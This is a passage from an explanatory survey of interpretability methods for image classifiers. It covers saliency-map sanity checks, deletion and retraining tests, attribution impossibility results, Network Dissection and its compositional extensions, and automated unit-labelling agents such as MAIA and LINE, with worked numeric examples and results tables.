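Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output closely resembles some heat maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map can easily conclude that the network relied on the bird.

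They traced the effect in a network with a single three-by-three filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter positions around it are active. This pattern is constant across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is constant too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

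Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation one could still make out the bird in its maps, and the measures that ignore signs stayed high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The explanation lies in the formula, which multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. Gradient times Input shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Take four pixels from a white digit on a black background:

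| Pixel | Brightness | Trained gradient | Trained product | Random gradient | Random product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Digit | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Digit | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

If the display shows only the size of each product, both networks produce a bright digit on an empty background. The signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, agree between the two networks for one digit pixel and disagree for the other, as expected by chance.

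Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients. The maps then looked random from about the third stage of randomisation, and their SSIM was a little over half that of the usual version. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication. Without it, however, the attributions no longer add up to the change in the score, which was one of the method's main attractions. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients had already replied that the method passes the test if one keeps the signs, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Neither defence helps Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't multiply by the input and sets negative signals to zero in the backward pass.

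### The dispute over the tests

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network responds mainly to the digit, and a correct map for a trained network highlights it too. The two maps may therefore look alike even if the explanation method depends on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and designed tasks in which a correct map must differ from an untrained network's map.

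In one task they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another they added a rectangle or a circle to some images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. They also put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with labels that depended on only one photograph. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant part in their examples, and its maps differed visibly from those of random networks, but plain gradient maps did equally well.

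The evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. The method still fails on ordinary photographs of a single centred object, where its maps look the same whether or not the network works. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both pass on a suitable task.

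Binder and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that noise gets an excellent score. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If A is random noise, its covariance with B is about zero, and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers for every map would therefore pass almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their good result.

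They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, whether trained or random, so the lake should stay blank in both maps. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of active units, one at least ten times as active as the other. By their theorem, the chance that random weights make the weak group outweigh a positive contribution from the strong one is at most about 3%. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, so randomising that layer may leave the class scores largely unchanged.

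Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients. Rankings on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark where the relevant objects are known, also conflict with the randomisation tests. Several of these researchers had helped invent LRP, which does badly under randomisation, but anyone can check their argument about noise. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, and recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass.

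Current practice roughly follows this view. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's known shortcomings and treats it as one diagnostic among others. It reports that SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised.

Even judging whether a method passes or fails requires a threshold. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of recognising crop diseases from photographs, applied cascading randomisation to 40 images from its apple classes. Grad-CAM's correlation with the original map dropped to 0.39 when the final classifier was random, and to between 0.15 and 0.18 once the middle and early layers were random as well. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, stayed at 0.75 and 0.81 for the first two stages, and the study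 concludes that it partly fails. Adebayo and colleagues had found SmoothGrad sensitive to shuffled labels, so whether a method passes can depend on the network, the data and the test.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Randomisation shows whether a map depends on the network at all. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, of whether the map picks out the right pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most important first, and records the class probability after each step. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

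Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9. Deleting the patches one by one in the order one map ranks them lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while using another map's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The averages over the five values are 0.32 and 0.56, so the first map scores better on deletion, where lower is better. No person has to judge whether the map looks sensible, and a map that highlights the road behind a car scores well if the network uses the road.

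Removing a pixel means putting something else in its place, which can distort the test. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored region is oval, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore begin insertion with a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 heat-map methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion test's ranking of the methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. They prove that this happens even when the network is just a weighted sum. Suppose one pixel has brightness 0.1 and weight 5, and another has brightness 1 and weight 2. Turning them black lowers the score by 0.5 and 2 respectively, so the second pixel matters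 more. Adding 0.5 to each instead raises the score by 2.5 and 1, so the first matters more. Black replacement therefore favours Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients, while added noise favours the plain gradient. Neither ranking is wrong, because each measures the network's response to a different change.

Insertion rankings were steadier, but for a bad reason. About 80% of a map's insertion score comes from images that look very unlike the training data, because the early images are mostly filler. The best-scoring methods make the image resemble the training data again in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues found that networks confidently name a class even for most images made only of filler.

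Both curves also measure only the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output along one sequence of altered images. The network might produce that output through different internal computations once most of the image is gone. This matters for questions with several sub-tasks. In the example of the gray block and the spheres to its left, a map could score well on deletion by ranking the block and the relevant sphere above everything else, without showing that the network has to find the block first.

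### A breast-MRI example

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much these choices matter in a medical setting. Their network classifies breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It is a transformer, which cuts images into patches and uses attention weights to combine information between them. One can therefore remove a patch by excluding it from the attention calculation, without painting over it. The table compares this attention masking with three kinds of replacement. Lower deletion scores are better.

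| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout uses gradients to combine attention weights across layers. With black replacement, the methods barely differ from a random order, probably because black patches disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, the difference is large. The researchers stress that the ranking of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout changes between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so we can't tell from these data which is better. HiResCAM, designed to keep the positions that Grad-CAM averages away, did worse than Grad-CAM in all four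 columns.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that comparing Grad-CAM with maps made from attention weights alone is unfair, because Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each class, whereas attention maps are the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind two attention methods at 0.407 and 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from its maps being specific to a class. The network classified only 57% of test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks, but the effect of the test's design on the ranking is hard to dismiss.

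### Removing pixels and retraining

Accuracy may fall after deletion because information has been lost or because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these causes with a test they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall even though the new networks were trained on altered images.

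A standard network had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the network, and the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information.

Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, on three datasets and at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. They also did no better than an edge filter. Two methods clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients across those copies. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why. Squaring the scores alone lifted the basic methods slightly above random, which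 suggests that they failed partly because they ranked pixels with strongly negative scores as the least important. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

The test has artefacts of its own. The retrained networks are not the network the map was meant to explain, and they may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. If two regions carry the same information, removing one need not lower accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on the removed region. The shape of the gap can also reveal the class. A map that covers a bird exactly leaves a plain area in the shape of a bird, and a new network can learn to recognise the silhouette, which would lower the map's score because it was precise. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with more natural-looking replacements because a fixed colour can distort the results.

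So a poor ROAR score is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. A sharp drop in accuracy is more informative, because it means the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

The tests so far compare methods on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit that applies to all methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which is based on the averaging rule from economics mentioned earlier.

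A function F with a single input x shows the problem. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, completeness forces the attribution to equal F(1) − F(0), whatever F does between those values.

| Function F(x) | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Score rises |
| 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 1 | Score falls |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | No effect |
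| 0 everywhere | 0 | No effect |

A feature can have an attribution of 1 whether a small increase in it would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two functions that are both flat near the input can also have different attributions. It may therefore be wrong to read a positive attribution as meaning that more of the feature would raise the score, or an attribution of zero as meaning that the feature does not matter.

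The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs, and to groups of inputs as well as single ones. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, there is a network that has both, provided the type of network is flexible enough to bend as in the table, as ordinary ReLU networks are. So even though the attribution correctly divides the change from the baseline, no rule for inferring local behaviour from it alone can guarantee better results than random guessing across all such networks.

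This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Predictions from Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, but so were those from plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover and which had sometimes done much better on tabular data. Single pixels are a hard test, because one pixel seldom matters much in a photograph and most people read heat maps by region.

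They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the network directly. To find out whether a network reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, one can vary those pixels and watch the output. They calculate that, for networks whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's scores do not add up to a difference in output. However, this does not guarantee that its heat maps are reliable.

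Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each trained network, stay the same after retraining, and always put one feature above the other. They mostly study tabular data and feature importance over a whole dataset, so their result does not directly limit a heat map for one photograph. But neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, and Hooker and colleagues' retrained networks performed well with only a tenth of them. Two equally accurate networks may therefore rely on different pixels of the same object, so a heat map that is faithful to one may be wrong for the other.

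## Network Dissection, which labels single units

Network Dissection labels single units instead of scoring regions of an image. It needs only one forward pass per image, with no gradients, and a set of images labeled with what appears at each position.

### From activations to a label

*Network Dissection* uses an image set called Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which combines five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 kinds of object, 234 object parts and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that belonged to a "left front cat leg" in one of the original datasets has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. The merger dropped words such as "left" and "top", so no unit's label can include a position.

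The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, interpolating between the cells, and keep the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the unit's masks with the labelled pixels of every concept, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.
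5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose an image has 16 pixels and the concept is "airplane". In the grid below, A marks pixels only in the airplane, U marks pixels only in the unit's mask, and B marks pixels in both.

```
.  .  .  .
.  B  B  A
.  B  A  A
U  .  .  .
```

Three pixels are in both masks and seven are in at least one, so the IoU for this image alone is 3/7, or about 0.43. But the method adds the counts over all images before dividing. If a second image contains a five-pixel airplane and the unit stays below its threshold, the union grows to 12 and the IoU drops to 3/12 = 0.25.

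A cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the high threshold keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5%, the IoU is only 0.1 even when the whole mask lies on the concept. According to *Network Dissection*, changing the cutoff changes how many units get labels but not how networks rank.

The researchers had people check the unit labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw 15 images per unit, with the regions that activated it most strongly highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a description. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) also sorted these units by type.

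| Layer | Units | Units people could describe | Of these, colour | Of these, object | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are fairly good in the last layer and poor in the first. However, human raters who see only the images that activate a unit cannot catch labels that are too general. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a unit that responds to the dogs and the cat in a set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits the activating images as well as "pet" does, but the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 3/6 for "animal". They tested 18 measures, including IoU,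 by removing labels from a correct concept or adding extra ones, to see whether the score fell as it should. IoU was one of only five that passed, so the score used to choose the labels is sounder than the human check on them.

### Depth, architecture and training task

As the table shows, colour units dominate the first layer of AlexNet and object units the last. Bau and colleagues found a similar trend near the end of VGG-16. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, compared with 28, 25, 9 and 8 two layers earlier. The VGG-16 counts are not comparable with those from 2017, because Bau and colleagues kept the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5% and used a segmentation network instead of human labels to mark the concepts.

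Zhou and colleagues compared architectures by counting the different concepts detected by at least one unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The researchers acknowledge that this count favours networks with more units. VGG had the highest count as a share of all units in the layer.

The training task also matters. Networks trained to recognise scenes had units for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several things in it. Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 networks trained without human labels, for example by predicting the order of video frames or solving jigsaw puzzles made from images. These had many texture units but few object units. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, presumably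 because its input contained no colour.

Labels can change when training continues on a new task. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their labels. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and two other dog units began responding to horses and cows. For most of the units that changed, the new concept had some visual similarity to the old one, such as a shared shape or texture.

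### The rotation experiment

Earlier research had suggested that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If that were true, a unit's label would reveal little about how the network organises information, because random mixtures could be labelled just as well.

*Network Dissection* tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet by replacing them with 256 random mixtures. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information. Take two units, one for wheels with activation w and one for leaves with activation l, and replace them with

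P = (w + l)/√2 and Q = (w − l)/√2

A wheel that gives w = 4 and l = 0 produces P ≈ 2.8 and Q ≈ 2.8, while a leaf that gives w = 0 and l = 4 produces P ≈ 2.8 and Q ≈ −2.8. P responds equally to both, so neither "wheel" nor "leaf" fits it well. But the next layer can recover the wheel activation as (P + Q)/√2, so a network with suitably adjusted weights would give exactly the same outputs.

After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotated one, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the same retraining without a rotation. A network can therefore be nearly as accurate as another that has far more units with clear labels.

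The experiment shows that single units match human concepts much better than random mixtures do, but a carefully chosen combination of units might match a concept better still. Zhou and colleagues concede that their method misses concepts that several units represent jointly.

A similar rotation may also happen during ordinary training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activations in each layer, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit. The researchers suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to mix its units while it learns.

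### Switching units off

A unit may respond to snow without affecting the network's decisions. To test whether units affect decisions, Bau and colleagues ablated units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, setting their outputs to zero without retraining the network. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

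| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units lowered accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6% on average. An earlier paper, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found that removing one unit could halve the accuracy for waterfalls while barely changing overall accuracy.

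Bau and colleagues conclude that the units break scene recognition into simpler sub-problems. The ablations support part of this, since each class depends on a small set of units. But the researchers selected those units by their importance and looked at their labels afterward. The snow unit might matter for ski resorts because of something else it responds to, such as bright slopes.

In experiments with a generative adversarial network, which produces images instead of classifying them, they selected units by label, which tests the labels more directly. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" in a network that generates images of churches removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 "door" units to be active added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the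 rest of the network is computing at that position, which the unit's label does not capture.

Unit labels can also help explain a single decision. Zhou and colleagues used a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the units' total activations, as in the earlier bicycle example, and listed the units that contributed most. For a photograph that it classified as "gardening", these included units for people, arms and potted plants. It misclassified another gardening photograph as "cutting vegetables", possibly because one of the top contributors, a table unit, had responded to the ground.

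### Units that respond to several things

Network Dissection gives a unit one label even if the unit responds to several concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single label with a logical formula. Its method starts with the concepts that have the highest IoU for a unit, combines them with others using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats the process up to a maximum length. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

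Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful formulas was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Those objects have little in common except vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. The formula partly makes up for the missing label, but a person still has to work out what the objects share. Any fixed list of concepts will have gaps, and Zhou and colleagues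 note that Broden lacks "the corner of a room". Later methods generate open-ended descriptions instead of choosing from a list.

The formulas led to some successful predictions. One unit that contributed strongly to the class "clean room" also responded to igloos, so Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the network changed its answer to "clean room". Another unit, which contributed to "swimming hole", responded to water that was not blue. Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in this network and several others. These are single examples, but correctly predicting an error is a stricter test of an explanation than achieving a higher IoU.

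The gain in IoU is limited evidence of better explanations, since longer formulas can fit the activations better without capturing anything meaningful. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured how much of a unit's strongest activation fell on pixels that matched its explanation. The average was 14% for single labels and 15% for formulas of three concepts. Most of the activation therefore lies outside the labelled area, even in the range that both methods set out to explain. This could be partly because a unit's enlarged feature map is too coarse to follow an object's outline.

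The search can also miss the best formula, because it discards all but a few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU up to a given length. The usual search returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The differences in IoU were small, for example 0.073 against 0.077 in the ResNet, but the wording can mislead even when the score is the same. The usual search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. The optimal search instead gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", with the same IoU.

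### Weaker activations

Both methods examine only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect this kind of selection leaves out. They switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image.

| Images that activate the unit most | Share of the unit's total effect |
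|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The strongest activations are a sensible place to start, because an image in the top 0.2% matters more than seven times as much as the average image, but a label based on them alone leaves most of the unit's effect unexplained. Unit 136, for example, responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and judging the description by how well it predicts the unit's activation on new images.

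Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both got the label "brown" at a looser threshold, which hid what distinguished them. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. Across all five ranges, they judged about 85% of units polysemantic, though they stress that this judgement is subjective.

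For the lowest activation range, 93% of the formulas were generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of formula in every range. Weak activations can therefore get a label even when they carry no particular meaning, so it helps to run the method on an untrained network before interpreting a label.

### Units that respond when something is absent

A unit can also be active because something is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a unit as one whose activation falls when the missing concept is added to the image. A network can build one with a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive weight from something else. Suppose a unit's activation equals that of a dog detector minus that of a spaniel-snout detector. It is high for a dog without a spaniel snout and falls when the snout appears.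 The images that activate the unit most contain no spaniel snouts, so a label based on them would be just "dog".

Hesse and colleagues looked for this behaviour in networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. They used a random patch, a patch that activated the unit strongly, or a patch that had produced the unit's lowest activations. The table shows the average activation afterwards.

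| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches suppressed the units far more than random patches did, which rules out the pasted edges as the main cause. The effect was smaller in a transformer but in the same direction. Some of the suppressing patches showed closely related classes. For instance, one unit that mattered for Border Collies responded to parts of that breed, and its activation fell when parts of a Leonberger appeared. This interpretation rests on a handful of examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

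The NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas does not identify units that a concept suppresses. "Water AND NOT blue" means that the unit's mask rarely overlaps with blue pixels, which would also be true if the unit ignored blue. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that followed a NOT, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 for random patches on the same units.

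The absence of a feature can also contribute to a network's errors. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, had a colourful patch beside it. During training, they penalised the network when its heat map for the "benign" score highlighted the patch. The network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the heat map for the "malignant" score as well raised this to 43%.

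### Unit labels and the gray-block question

Dissecting a network that answers the question about spheres to the left of the small gray block might reveal units for "small", "gray", "cube" and "sphere". Broden would be a poor source of labels for this, but one could make a mask for each property from CLEVR's scene data. The resulting list of units would show that the network has the concepts needed to answer the question, but not whether it finds the block first or merely checks for spheres anywhere in the image.

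Formulas would capture somewhat more. A unit that is active only on the block could receive the label "small AND gray AND cube", which matches the result of the program's first few functions. But AND, OR and NOT cannot express "to the left of". Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" to future work, and La Rosa and Gilpin cite a 2022 extension that added relative position. Such an operator might reveal a unit that is active only on spheres to the left of a small gray cube. That would be good evidence that the network represents the relation, but it would not show whether the network located the cube first and then the spheres to its left, or located the spheres first and then checked for a cube to the right of each.

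Ablation could at least expose the shortcut. If switching off the cube units never changes the answer to questions of this type, the network is probably not using them to find the block. If the answers do change, the network depends on those units at some step, but the test does not show which one.

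## Written descriptions of units, from MILAN to MAIA

From 2022, researchers introduced methods that describe units in free text or search a much larger vocabulary, instead of choosing from Network Dissection's fixed list of labels. These descriptions can be more precise, but they are harder to check because usually no dataset marks where, for example, "small round beards" appear.

### Captions and matching

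MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a captioning network to describe units. The network receives the images that activate a unit most, with highlights on the regions where the unit is active. It learned from about 60,000 descriptions that people had written for units in seven vision networks.

Captioning networks tend to produce vague phrases such as "animals", which are common in the training data and seldom wrong. MILAN counteracts this by choosing the description d that has the highest mutual information with the highlighted regions E:

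log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term measures how likely the description is for these regions, and the second how likely it is for any unit. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.30 for these regions and 0.20 in general, while "dog ears" has 0.10 and 0.01. "Animals" is the likelier caption, but MILAN chooses "dog ears" because the regions make it ten times as likely as usual, and "animals" only 1.5 times.

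CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) labels each unit with a word from a chosen vocabulary instead of writing a caption. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image in a large collection, which gives one list of scores per word. The method then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations on the same images. The images need no labels and the vocabulary is easy to change, but the method can't find the right word if the vocabulary lacks it.

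Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues, 2025) combines three existing models. A captioning model describes the image regions that activate a unit most, a language model condenses the captions into candidate labels, and an image generator produces pictures of each candidate. The method then checks which pictures activate the unit.

MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect derive candidate descriptions from images that strongly activate the unit. If all of these images show men in suits, they are not enough to determine whether the unit responds to the tie, the collar or the chin.

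### One unit in MAIA's loop

One can separate such possibilities by changing the image and measuring the unit's response again. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated this with MAIA, an agent built on the vision-language model GPT-4V. The model writes short programs that can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images with the highest activations, generate new images from text, or edit an image. It uses the results of each experiment to revise its list of hypotheses and write the next program.

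MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* follows MAIA's work on one unit:

1. The images that activate the unit most show people in formal clothes, and close-ups of chins and necks.
2. MAIA lists three hypotheses: facial expressions, chins and neckties.
3. It generates a picture of a face and adds a bow tie. The unit's activation rises.

The face and chin were there before the edit, so they can't explain the increase. The description therefore changes from a part of the body to something worn around the neck. More images can narrow the description further. For example, Rott Shaham and colleagues show MAIA generating images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer matters.

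The experiments depend on image tools that sometimes produce images that don't match the instructions. "Replace the bow tie with a plain shirt" works more reliably than "remove the bow tie", so the researchers told MAIA to avoid removals. They also report that MAIA sometimes confirms its first guess too readily or draws conclusions from very few images. To limit this, MAIA can send the results to a separate copy of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to the hypotheses.

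MAIA's instructions may introduce another bias. They call for specific descriptions, such as "dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog", and for MAIA to update its hypotheses only when new images activate the unit more strongly than earlier ones. Both rules favour a description of whatever activates the unit most, even if the unit also responds to many other things.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the descriptions on 100 units from each of three networks. GPT-4 used each description to write prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven that should not. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts using the same tools. The researchers also built 85 artificial units with known behaviour, such as responding to a dog only if the image also shows a leash. Judges preferred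 MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to the experts' in 53%.

### Two methods from 2026

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones.

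For unit 1255, the initial labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop found that "weightlifting" activated the unit more strongly. The final summary step proposed "table-based exercise", which scored lower, so LINE kept "weightlifting". On average, 25% of its final labels were concepts the language model had proposed rather than names from the initial vocabulary.

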